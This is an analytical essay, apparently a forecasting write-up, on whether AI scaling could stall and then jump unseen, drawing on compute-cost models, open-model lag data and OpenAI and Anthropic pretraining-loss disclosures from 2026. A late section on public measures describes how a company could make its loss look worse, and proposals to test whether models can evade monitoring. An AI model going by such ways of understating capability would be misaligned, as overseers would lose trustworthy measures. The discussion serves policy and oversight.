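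The essayist Gwern Branwen added about a year later that GPT-3 had used up only one kind of overhang, the gap between what AI projects usually cost and what an industrial research group can spend without much argument. Going further, he wrote, would require far larger budgets. These would still be tiny compared with those of big science or drug development, but nobody with access to that kind of money was convinced. He had seen some imitation of GPT-3 but no model a hundred times larger. Other overhangs remained, and some were growing as computing got cheaper.

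Gwern's distinction helps explain why OpenAI's own jumps took different amounts of time. GPT-3 came fifteen months after GPT-2 and cost about a hundred times as much to train, but that was still only about $4 million. GPT-4 used 68 times GPT-3's compute and finished pretraining 27 months after GPT-3. OpenAI believed in scaling and had Microsoft's support, so disbelief can't explain the longer gap. Compute grew about 6.5-fold a year over that period. At the same pace, the quiet firms would need nearly five years to go from GPT-4's scale to a GPT-6.

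The episode supports Manheim's claim that rich companies can overlook a profitable technology for years, even when a competitor has demonstrated it in public. But his ending requires a sudden investment, which the same executives who overlooked the technology would have to approve.

### Whether a worse version comes first

Many AI researchers doubt that capability will ever jump far ahead of what came before. Shah and his colleagues at Google DeepMind base their safety plans on approximate continuity, the expectation that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort.

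Their argument rests partly on how research works. When thousands of people try to improve something, the work divides into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one still leaves progress limited by the rest. If the problems are alternatives to one another, total progress is the sum of many contributions, and single surprises mostly average out. Researchers also take the easiest gains early, which makes an enormous gain late in the process less likely.

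One source of evidence is a search for historical discontinuities that Katja Grace led at AI Impacts. Her team looked for inventions that improved some measure by more than a century's worth of progress in one step. They found several, but only after a long search through many technologies, and Grace concluded that such a jump in AI was fairly unlikely based on the historical record.

One of her cases resembles the quiet timeline. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was far larger than any ship before it. It needed no new scientific discovery. Its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, wanted a much bigger hull, and backers paid for it. So money and ambition can produce a discontinuity. The ship then lost a fortune as a passenger liner, and nobody built a longer one for about forty years. Losses like this make investors prefer smaller steps.

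Shah and colleagues also look at AI, where scores averaged over many tasks have been fairly predictable, with errors of up to 20 percentage points when extrapolating across a tenfold increase in compute. On single tasks, abilities sometimes appear at a threshold. The researchers found only a few cases in which accuracy rose from chance to more than 90% in one model generation, such as GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems. Both of the examples they describe followed an increase in compute of about tenfold or more.

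The quiet timeline is compatible with much of this. Approximate continuity concerns how capability changes with inputs, and Shah and colleagues at DeepMind explicitly assume nothing about how it changes over calendar time. A firm that multiplies its compute a hundredfold in one run could follow the smooth curve exactly and still surprise everyone, because it would skip the intermediate points. It would also cross many thresholds at once. Shah and colleagues find continuity reassuring because it lets developers test each generation before they build the next, but a firm that skips generations loses that chance.

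Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of models on human feedback, gave a different reason to expect gradual progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely useful machine, someone will usually have built a slightly worse one. That version would already be worth a lot of money, so people would sell it, and the world would change a good deal before the better one appeared. He therefore expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled within a single year.

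The best reply is that a worse version exists only if people have been trying to build one. Christiano's argument assumes that many people are competing to build the technology, and the base rates that Shah and colleagues cite come from fields where people were working hard. A firm that multiplied its spending on a neglected technology could build something far better than anything on sale, much as Brunel did with ships.

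The reply would be strong if no smaller models came first in Manheim's scenario, but his firms have already sold some and worked up to GPT-4's size by 2026. The reply therefore applies only to the last step, from 2026 to early 2027, when several companies are competing. They would have good reason to sell a model ten times larger than GPT-4 while they waited for the chips to train one a hundred times larger.

 

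### Whether one actor keeps the lead

Suppose one firm does make the jump before the others. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of what happens next. A firm invests *i* dollars in training. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, and the available methods determine how good a model those operations produce:

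performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the firm with the largest budget moves ahead again while the others reach its earlier level.

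In this model the biggest spender discovers each new ability first and keeps a lead over everyone else, but loses its monopoly on any particular ability. How long the monopoly lasts is easy to work out. If the leader spends k times as much as a follower, and the cost of a given performance falls by a factor of g each year, then:

years until the follower catches up with the leader's present model = log k / log g

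A follower can match a leader that spends ten times as much once costs have fallen tenfold. If methods improve sixfold a year and chips 1.4-fold, as in the real world, costs fall 8.4-fold a year and the follower catches up in about 13 months. With only the gains that Patel and Han measured in small models, catching up takes 2.4 years. In the most pessimistic case for the quiet timeline, where methods and chips each improve 1.2-fold a year, it takes more than six years. Slow progress in the years of neglect makes the potential smaller, but it also gives whoever releases it a longer lead.

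The formula assumes that both firms keep their spending constant and use the same methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders have raised their spending faster than others and have become more reluctant to publish what they learn, both of which lengthen the lead. A ceiling on useful performance shortens it. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so even the richest company gains almost nothing from a better one. Much of the office work in Manheim's story may have a similar ceiling, but negotiating prices does not, because even a slightly better model can win consistently.

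### How closely followers follow today

Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, give a rough measure of how fast abilities spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open models trailed by similar amounts when they were released, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1. The true lag may be longer, since the leading companies could have had equally good models in private before releasing them.

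Open models' lag is also longer on some kinds of work. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, compared models on cybersecurity tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier put the lag on such tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, which developers cannot see in advance.

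Followers can match a leading model with far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and gives it a capability score of 147. The Chinese company Moonshot matched that score six and a half months later with Kimi K2.5, using 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 86 times fewer. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative and the scores are uncertain by several points, but the gap in compute is too large for these uncertainties to matter much.

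No company is far ahead of its competitors with closed models. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on Epoch AI's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon just below them (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### Rivals who had never scaled

These short lags depend on years of competition. Moonshot and DeepSeek had their own clusters and engineers who had trained several generations of large models. They could also read published research, study the leaders' products, and even train on the output of those products. If rivals had not been scaling at all, they would have none of these advantages when the first firm made its jump.

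Rivals would have the money to follow, and they would soon learn the most valuable fact, that a much larger model works. GPT-3 attracted imitators within about a year. A rival with suitable chips could try to copy the leader in six months to a year, while one that had to build a very large data centre would need two to three years before it could start training. The lag would then be similar to the time a release takes, rather than the three months that separate experienced competitors. For comparison, the original GPT-4 and o3 are two years apart. A firm with such a lead could also use its better model to speed up its own research.

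Limited chip supply might extend the lead further. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made between one and two million H100s in 2024, at the height of an AI boom, so the order for 900,000 would have taken about half of that year's output or more. Without the boom, TSMC would make far fewer. A firm that placed such an order in the quiet timeline might wait years for delivery, and any rival that ordered later would have to wait longer.

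## Whether the build-up could go unseen

Nvidia and TSMC would both know about an order for 900,000 chips, and Nvidia's investors would hear of it soon after. Other progress is easier to hide. A firm can improve its methods, or move chips it already owns from serving customers to training, and outsiders will see nothing until it releases a product. Manheim's fifth premise is that a whole build-up can go unnoticed.

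The loss of OpenAI's pretrained models began to fall much faster around February 2026, but the public found out only on 22 November, when OpenAI released the figures.

### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

Pachocki published the losses, which he calls log-perplexity, of 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. He wrote that this would show competitors more clearly where the company stands, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. The losses were measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data so that no model could memorise it.

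GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) also reports these figures. Losses fell below 0.8 in 2026. 凤凰网 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. GPT-4 gave the correct next token a probability of 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra gave it 47% (geometric averages, as before).

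METR's Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to these losses, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times. The chart places public models at their release dates, so OpenAI's researchers must have seen the first improvements before February.

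Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The exception is GPT-4.5, a larger model that reached a loss of 0.876 in February 2025. GPT-5.5, from 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the steep fall only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached.

The rest of the fall took GPT-6.2 Astra well below the old trend, whether that trend is drawn from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A line from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4.5 falls by 0.039 a year and would reach 0.81 in November 2026. A line from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 falls by only 0.017 a year and would reach 0.85 by then.

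### Why the loss fell so fast

One explanation is that AI now speeds up AI research. Coding agents write and run experiments, researchers find better methods sooner, and each new model makes the next one easier to build. If this is the main cause, other companies with similar tools should have sped up at about the same time, and the fast decline should continue.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes a more ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips grew. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. By gw's count, five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months.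 OpenAI therefore had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply the research it had saved up, and then use its spare chips in a few overlapping steps, each larger than the last. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

On this account, the sharp fall should appear only at a company that had neglected pretraining, and should slow once the company has used up its backlog. The fall shows no sign of slowing yet, since the unreleased model improved on GPT-6.2 Astra by another 0.029. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI considers a similar avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027. A backlog from 2024 and 2025 would not easily explain a second one so soon.

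The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. OpenAI tested its models only on code, and developers have trained recent models more heavily on code, so these models might have improved more at predicting code than at anything else. OpenAI also admits that the test sample is small. If Ord is right, the break should shrink or vanish on other kinds of text.

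Ivanov tested part of this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured their losses on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material, all of it newer than the models' training data. The three losses correlated strongly, and the choice between them made little difference to his results. That weakens the objection about code, but Ivanov could not test OpenAI's models, and the open models may have been trained on a different mix of data.

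Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artifact but points out that its units may be inconsistent. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model can improve without its loss per token falling. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.861 in GPT-4's units. This error would hide progress before 2026 and make the later fall in loss look more sudden than it was.

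### Anthropic's losses

Anthropic published its own losses on 4 December, so we can compare two companies with similar tools. The losses below come from 凤凰网 and are listed with release dates for the public models and Anthropic's dates for the others. The 凤凰网 article dates Fable 5.2's release to September, but Anthropic released it on 9 November, when it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

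| Date | Model | Status | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Claude 1 | Public | 0.313 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Public | 0.295 |
| June 2024 – February 2025 | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Public | 0.279 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Announced | 0.250 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Public | 0.250 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Public | 0.248 |
| August 2026 | Internal model | Unreleased | 0.238 |
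| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Public | 0.243 |
| September 2026 | Internal model | Unreleased | 0.231 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Public | 0.237 |
| November 2026 | Internal model | Unreleased | 0.225 |

From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview in April to Fable 5.2 in November, it fell by 0.013, or 0.022 a year, which is nearly the same rate. The fall is much faster only when unreleased models are included. Measured to the internal model of November, the rate since April is 0.042 a year, about twice the earlier rate. Part of that difference is due to timing, because a company has an internal model months before it would have released it.

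According to Techkoll, METR also finds that Anthropic's loss has fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling. Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, not the loss values.

The comparison favours gw's explanation. Anthropic's researchers have coding agents at least as good as OpenAI's, so if these agents were the main cause, Anthropic's loss should have dropped about as sharply. A company that had kept improving its pretraining would have no backlog to release. AI assistance may still have helped OpenAI clear its backlog faster. A twofold speedup at Anthropic, if real, also needs an explanation.

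### Why capability scores did not jump

If pretraining improved so much, tests of ability should show it. Two indices that combine many tests, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own, show no break at the corresponding time. METR's report on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes its index.

A rough calculation shows how large the break might have been. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. At that ratio, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year. OpenAI's best score on the same index rose by about 17 points a year, from 149 for o3 in April 2025 to 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

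In a note of 5 December, Kinniment and two co-authors offer a possible explanation. Models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, and both indices let them write as much as they need. A model can therefore gain many points while its loss stays the same, as o1 and o3 did. Kinniment and her co-authors add that OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much of their performance comes from each of the two abilities. METR treats such notes as unfinished research that has had less review than its reports.

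Other evidence fits this. Ivanov found that open-weight models still gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index at equal loss, which was about half of their total progress. Kaplan acknowledges OpenAI's finding that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. The break might therefore show up in tests that allow only short answers.

But for the total to rise steadily, the gains from reasoning must have slowed just as the gains from pretraining grew. This could have happened if OpenAI moved chips and researchers from reasoning to pretraining. The missing break would be simpler to explain if the fall in loss were an artifact, since a loss that only appeared to fall would not raise any scores. An artifact would not explain the short-answer finding, though, or the mathematical breakthroughs that OpenAI's models began to make at a loss of about 0.76.

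### How far this was a stored gain

If gw is right, OpenAI had an overhang of unused methods and chips and released it in about half a year. That would be a real case of the process Manheim imagines, and outsiders could not measure it as it happened.

Most of the capability OpenAI released probably came from better methods and data rather than more compute. Its models' loss fell by 16% between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra. Under DeepMind's formula, with its 2022 constants, even ten thousand times GPT-4's compute would lower the loss by only about 6%. The two figures are for different kinds of text, and extra compute may help more with code, but the difference is large.

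OpenAI's researchers also had much better conditions than researchers would have in the quiet timeline. They found their improvements at one of the largest AI companies, with chips for experiments and engineers who had already trained several generations of models. The firms in Manheim's scenario neglect every stage of training, while OpenAI had neglected only one and was scaling up another, reinforcement learning, in the meantime.

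The release also did not put OpenAI far ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, slightly below Claude Fable 5.2's 179.4, although Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. The capability that customers could buy kept rising at about its usual rate.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In early November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic, which had let METR see confidential data. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) calls the study "heavily redacted" and reports its main finding as a possible twofold speedup.

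The published version included a graph of capability scores for public models and several unnamed ones. dprkay (2026) redrew it in different ways in *dprkay's Shortform* to see which explanations fitted. METR's trend line rises by 29 points a year, while Epoch AI's trend for the best models from all companies rises by 16.6. dprkay thought that Anthropic's largest models, plotted on their own, also fitted a jump at the first Mythos model followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump alone as the explanation. dprkay objected that the trend lines strongly influenced how readers would interpret the graph, although METR was not free to share most of the data behind them.

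In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread with later entries on the METR study, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that reinforcement learning may explain why Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. OpenAI's scores had sped up by about as much in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. People attributed OpenAI's speedup to reinforcement learning and Anthropic's to AI agents helping with research, but the two look alike. Anthropic may simply have reached large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI.

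Anthropic's loss curve, published a month after the assessment, shows that the loss of its public models fell a third to a half faster from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2 than before. Over the same period, the models' scores began to rise about twice as fast. The smaller change in loss slightly supports nostalgebraist's explanation, because reinforcement learning raises scores without lowering loss. It doesn't rule out the other explanation, because agents could also have sped up the work on reinforcement learning.

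Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who strongly suspected that the full METR report already contained Anthropic's losses. If so, the evaluators had the evidence in November, but readers had to take their conclusion on trust.

### What outsiders could see at the time

| Information | When outsiders get it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Products | On release | How good the unreleased models are |
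| Benchmark scores | Soon after release | Abilities that the tests do not cover |
| Capital spending | Every quarter | How much of it pays for training |
| Data centres | During construction | Which models the chips are training |
| Pretraining loss | When the company chooses | What post-training will add |
| Unreleased models | When the company chooses | What its staff already use them for |
| Division of chips between training, experiments and customers | Rarely, and in rough terms | Whether a large run is under way |

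Public scores gave no warning of the change in pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) appeared in April, two months after the break in OpenAI's loss. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted later results. Three of the measures had sped up, and the best description was a separate line for reasoning models that rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. The fourth, a set of machine-learning problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools, had not sped up. The study identified an acceleration that began in 2024 but did not detect the new one.

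Some outsiders had the right idea without the figures. Raschka argued throughout 2025 that pretraining was not levelling off, while most attention went to reinforcement learning. He welcomed OpenAI's chart as the first support for this from a closed company.

Outsiders also usually overestimate how much compute Anthropic's training runs require, according to the company, which disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders could see the data centres and the spending, and they attributed progress from better methods to the chips.

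In Manheim's scenario, the public benchmarks hit their ceilings in 2026, so progress seems to stop. Something like this does happen, and Kinniment writes in the title of a report that the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure". But METR responded by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff judged none of the evaluations useful. So a ceiling hides progress only until someone writes harder tests, and it is unclear who would write them in the quiet timeline.

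Companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones by less time than in Manheim's story. In September 2026, Anthropic already had an internal model that scored 181.8, higher than the 179.4 of Claude Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November. Its best internal model in November scored 186.3, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. That lead equals about five months of progress at Epoch AI's rate for the whole industry, or three at METR's rate for Anthropic.

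### Public measures and laws

Loss has advantages as a public measure of hidden progress. It is a single number, it does not reach a ceiling as quickly as a benchmark, and a company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki wants companies to base common limits on it.

Kaplan objects that a company could easily make its loss look worse. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, train partly towards a different goal, or test the model on text formatted differently from the training text. Customers don't pay for low loss, so none of this would hurt sales. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, however capable it was. Understating a score on a broad set of tests is harder, because the company must either sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor is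 more likely to catch a lie.

Anthropic therefore proposes using several measures together. Companies would keep loss as an early warning and also track capability scores after post-training, internal tests of whether models can evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that research still involves people. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's and test its unreleased models. This most directly addresses the problem in Manheim's 2027, when the strongest models exist only inside the firms that built them.

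The law requires much less. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) summarises two state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish frameworks from January 2027 and to report incidents within 72 hours. Under SB 53, large developers must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but the public has no right to read them. Neither law requires a company to publish its losses, the scores of its unreleased models or how it divides its chips.

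Both laws also define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of Anthropic's models from 2026 fall below that threshold. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding it in a single training run, and Anthropic has urged lawmakers since June to lower it to 10²⁵. The 2025 and 2026 models in Manheim's scenario, trained with one to two times 10²⁵ operations, would fall below the current threshold. But his scenario would be unlikely to have such laws, since nobody in it worries about frontier models.

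### A few billion dollars

In Manheim's scenario, firms hide the cost of their data centres in their accounts. A listed company can be vague about what its spending is for, but it has to report the total. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that those four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025. That is roughly a hundred times Manheim's "few billion dollars here and there", and it was public knowledge.

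A $5 billion training run is easy to hide in a spending total of about $500 billion, because it is only about 1% of the total. The quiet firms would have much smaller totals. In 2020, Google and Microsoft were each spending roughly $20 billion a year on buildings and equipment. The $5 billion run requires $28 billion worth of chips, so a firm at that level would more than double its spending if it paid for them within a year.

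Its supplier's accounts would show the purchase too. Nvidia's data-centre sales were $15 billion in the year to January 2023, just before the boom. American accounting rules make a company disclose when one customer provides a tenth or more of its revenue, though it doesn't have to name the customer. With servers and cooling, 900,000 H100s would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The firm would therefore have to negotiate with a power company and apply for permits well before the chips arrived.

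Manheim could reply that people would notice all this but mistake it for an ordinary expansion of cloud services, which seems plausible for a year or two. In his scenario, an analyst would probably ask whether Microsoft was overspending and have no reason to ask what the chips could train. Andy Jones did ask that in 2020, using public figures, but he was already worried about what he would find.

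## Whether safety-minded founders and researchers changed the date

Manheim imagines a history without Jones's worry, among other things, and concludes that AGI would then arrive later, more steeply and with less preparation. Nobody can observe that history, and much of the disagreement over the safety movement comes from people comparing the real world with different alternatives.

### Comparing history with an alternative

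The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of counterfactual claims in *Counterfactuals* (1973). On his account, "Without Yudkowsky, OpenAI would not exist" is true if OpenAI does not exist in the possible worlds that lack Yudkowsky but otherwise differ from ours as little as possible. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin's *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996) advises historians who reason this way to change as few established facts as possible, hold fixed whatever doesn't depend on the change, and check that the altered fact could have coexisted with the rest of the story.

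Manheim's scenario changes more than one fact. Without Yudkowsky's conversations with Altman and others, OpenAI might plausibly never have started. But removing those conversations would not have prevented Hinton's alarm, which came in 2023 after he saw what large models could do. When a commenter suggested that a chatbot company such as Replika might have rediscovered large language models anyway, Manheim asked whether the commenter was just adding another point at which history could have diverged. One could ask Manheim the same question about ASML's licences in his own scenario.

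People also mix up two kinds of effect. An action can change whether something happens, or only when. Newton worked out calculus in the 1660s and Leibniz in the 1670s, so without Newton we would still have calculus, about ten years later. Landau-Taylor's charge is of this second kind:

effect on date = date of AGI without the action − date of AGI with it

Effects measured this way do not add up to 100%. A comment under an essay by Christiano gives the example of two co-founders, neither of whom would have started the company without the other. Each is credited with the company's full impact, so their separate effects add up to twice that impact. The opposite happens when either founder would have started the company alone. Neither then has a separate effect, although the company would not exist if both were removed. So Yudkowsky may have been necessary to OpenAI even if several other people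 were too, and a movement can have a large effect even if almost none of its members does individually.

### From Yudkowsky's conferences to Anthropic

Yudkowsky at first wanted to build superhuman AI. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists his writings from 1998 to 2002, among them "Coding a Transhuman AI" and "The Plan to Singularity". Between 2004 and 2009 his institute started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and gained Peter Thiel as a donor. Thiel then became DeepMind's first investor, and Alton, in *The end is nigh*, credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce Thiel to the company.

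DeepMind's founders already had the goal, however. Shane Legg finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008, two years before the company existed. The safety circle gave the founders access to an investor, Peter Thiel, who did not find the idea absurd. The circle's own money mattered less than is sometimes claimed. In a comment headed *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn corrects the claim that he funded DeepMind from the start, explaining that his fund skipped the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. Without Thiel, Hassabis and Legg would have kept looking for investors, and might have needed another year or given up.

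OpenAI is a better example for the accusers. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, and called him "critical in the decision" to start the company. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, says Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize, but Altman wrote only that he might one day deserve the peace prize for speeding up AGI. Yudkowsky was by then calling for a halt to work on AGI, so Altman was teasing him as well as praising him.

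Altman's other recollections suggest that few people would have taken his place. Fortune (2025) reports that he told Bloomberg "people were afraid to talk to me" in 2014 because he wanted to start an AGI effort. He pursued Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, until Sutskever agreed to join. In Barchart's *We Got Very Close to Not Starting OpenAI*, he describes 2015 as a year of decisions that could easily have gone the other way, when AGI sounded crazy and DeepMind seemed "impossibly far ahead". These statements fit what others recall of the period, although founders like to remember their companies as daring.

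DeepMind also prompted the founding of OpenAI. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, the founders wanted a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. People who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Each company was partly a response to the one before, so a small change in 2010 might have prevented all three. But if Google had built a similar laboratory from its own staff and alarmed the same people, OpenAI and Anthropic might still have been founded.

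All this is good evidence about why particular people acted, but weaker evidence about the date of AGI, which also depends on what Google, Microsoft and Baidu would have done if OpenAI had never been founded.

### What other companies knew about scale

One commenter on Manheim's essay guesses that without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement, AI progress in 2025 would have been six months to a year behind where it was, under different companies and with less attention to the danger. Philosophy classes already covered thinking machines, Deep Blue had been a major cultural event, and Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were already predicting when computers would match people. In the commenter's view, engineers with better neural networks would have tried them on Go and chatbots anyway. Yudkowsky's introductions sped things up, but other people would have met other investors a little later.

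The history of language research supports much of this. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) pointed out that hundreds of billions of words were available online, while researchers still compared methods on a million words or less. The two Microsoft researchers chose a task in which a program picks between words that people confuse, such as "principal" and "principle". Training data was free because well-edited text already contains the right word. They trained on up to a billion words, and every method they tried was still improving at that size.

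In 2007, Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google published *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*. Their models were tables of how often sequences of up to five words occurred in as many as two trillion words of text, more than six times the amount GPT-3 later learned from. Translations kept improving as the tables grew. Google did this work to get better translations, and nobody involved needed a theory of superintelligence to do it.

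Sutskever told a conference in 2014, while still working for Google, that a big enough network with enough data was bound to succeed. In 2015 Andrew Dai and Quoc Le, also at Google, tried pretraining a network on plain text, three years before the first GPT. In January 2017 a Google team described a language model with up to 137 billion parameters that used only a small part of them for each word. Later that year, a Baidu study by Hestness and colleagues found regular gains from scale in translation, speech, images and language modelling.

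So people outside the safety movement had the knowledge, but few acted on it. In *Data Catalysis* (2007), a post on his blog Earning My Turns, the language researcher Fernando Pereira wrote that a few dozen servers costing much less than $1 million would be enough for the largest project anyone in academia would want to do. That was a sensible estimate for the methods of 2007, but it also shows how researchers can have access to more computing power and see no use for it.

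OpenAI released GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters that summer, and Google trained one with 11 billion by October. Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020, three months before GPT-3. That is almost exactly the "GPT-2.5 level" that cloud companies reach in 2021 in Manheim's scenario. Google's model used about a tenth of GPT-3's compute.

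These companies had seen GPT-2, though. Google's model came eight months after GPT-2, and the first imitators of GPT-3 took about a year, but these followers already knew that the larger model worked. The commenter's estimate of six months to a year is about as long as those delays, so it looks like a minimum. Without a leader, somebody at Google would have had to persuade the company to build a model of GPT-2's size, then one of GPT-3's, and then to sell it to the public as a chatbot. If each decision came eight to twelve months late, the total delay would be two to three years, roughly how far behind Manheim puts his world in 2025. Cheaper chips would shorten the later delays. One to three years seems the most reasonable range for how far behind the state of the art would be in 2025, and I would not put much weight on either end.

 

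Altman came to see rivals as close behind. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which Willison quotes, he proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on a home computer, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage similar releases and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. By then others could clearly have replaced OpenAI, and OpenAI was partly holding them back. Any large effect on the date must therefore come from the years before about 2020, when hardly anyone else wanted to do what OpenAI was doing.

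### How often a discoverer has a double

Sociologists have studied a broader version of the same question for a century. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (Merton, 1961) examines 264 such cases, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Merton concluded that scientific discoveries are normally made by more than one person independently, and that many apparent exceptions arose because a second researcher stopped work after hearing of the first one's discovery.

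The historian Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that the same numbers fit a lottery. Suppose 1,000 discoveries are ripe, and each attracts one successful discoverer on average, at random. The chance that a given discovery attracts nobody is then e⁻¹, or 37%. By the same arithmetic, about 368 discoveries find one discoverer, 184 find two and 61 find three. Merton's 179 and 51 are close to that. So a long list of doubles is compatible with a world in which more than a third of ripe discoveries go unmade for a generation. More generally, if a discovery attracts m other independent discoverers on average, then:

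chance that nobody else makes it = e^(−m)

With m = 1, a discoverer has a double 63% of the time. With m = 3, it is 95%.

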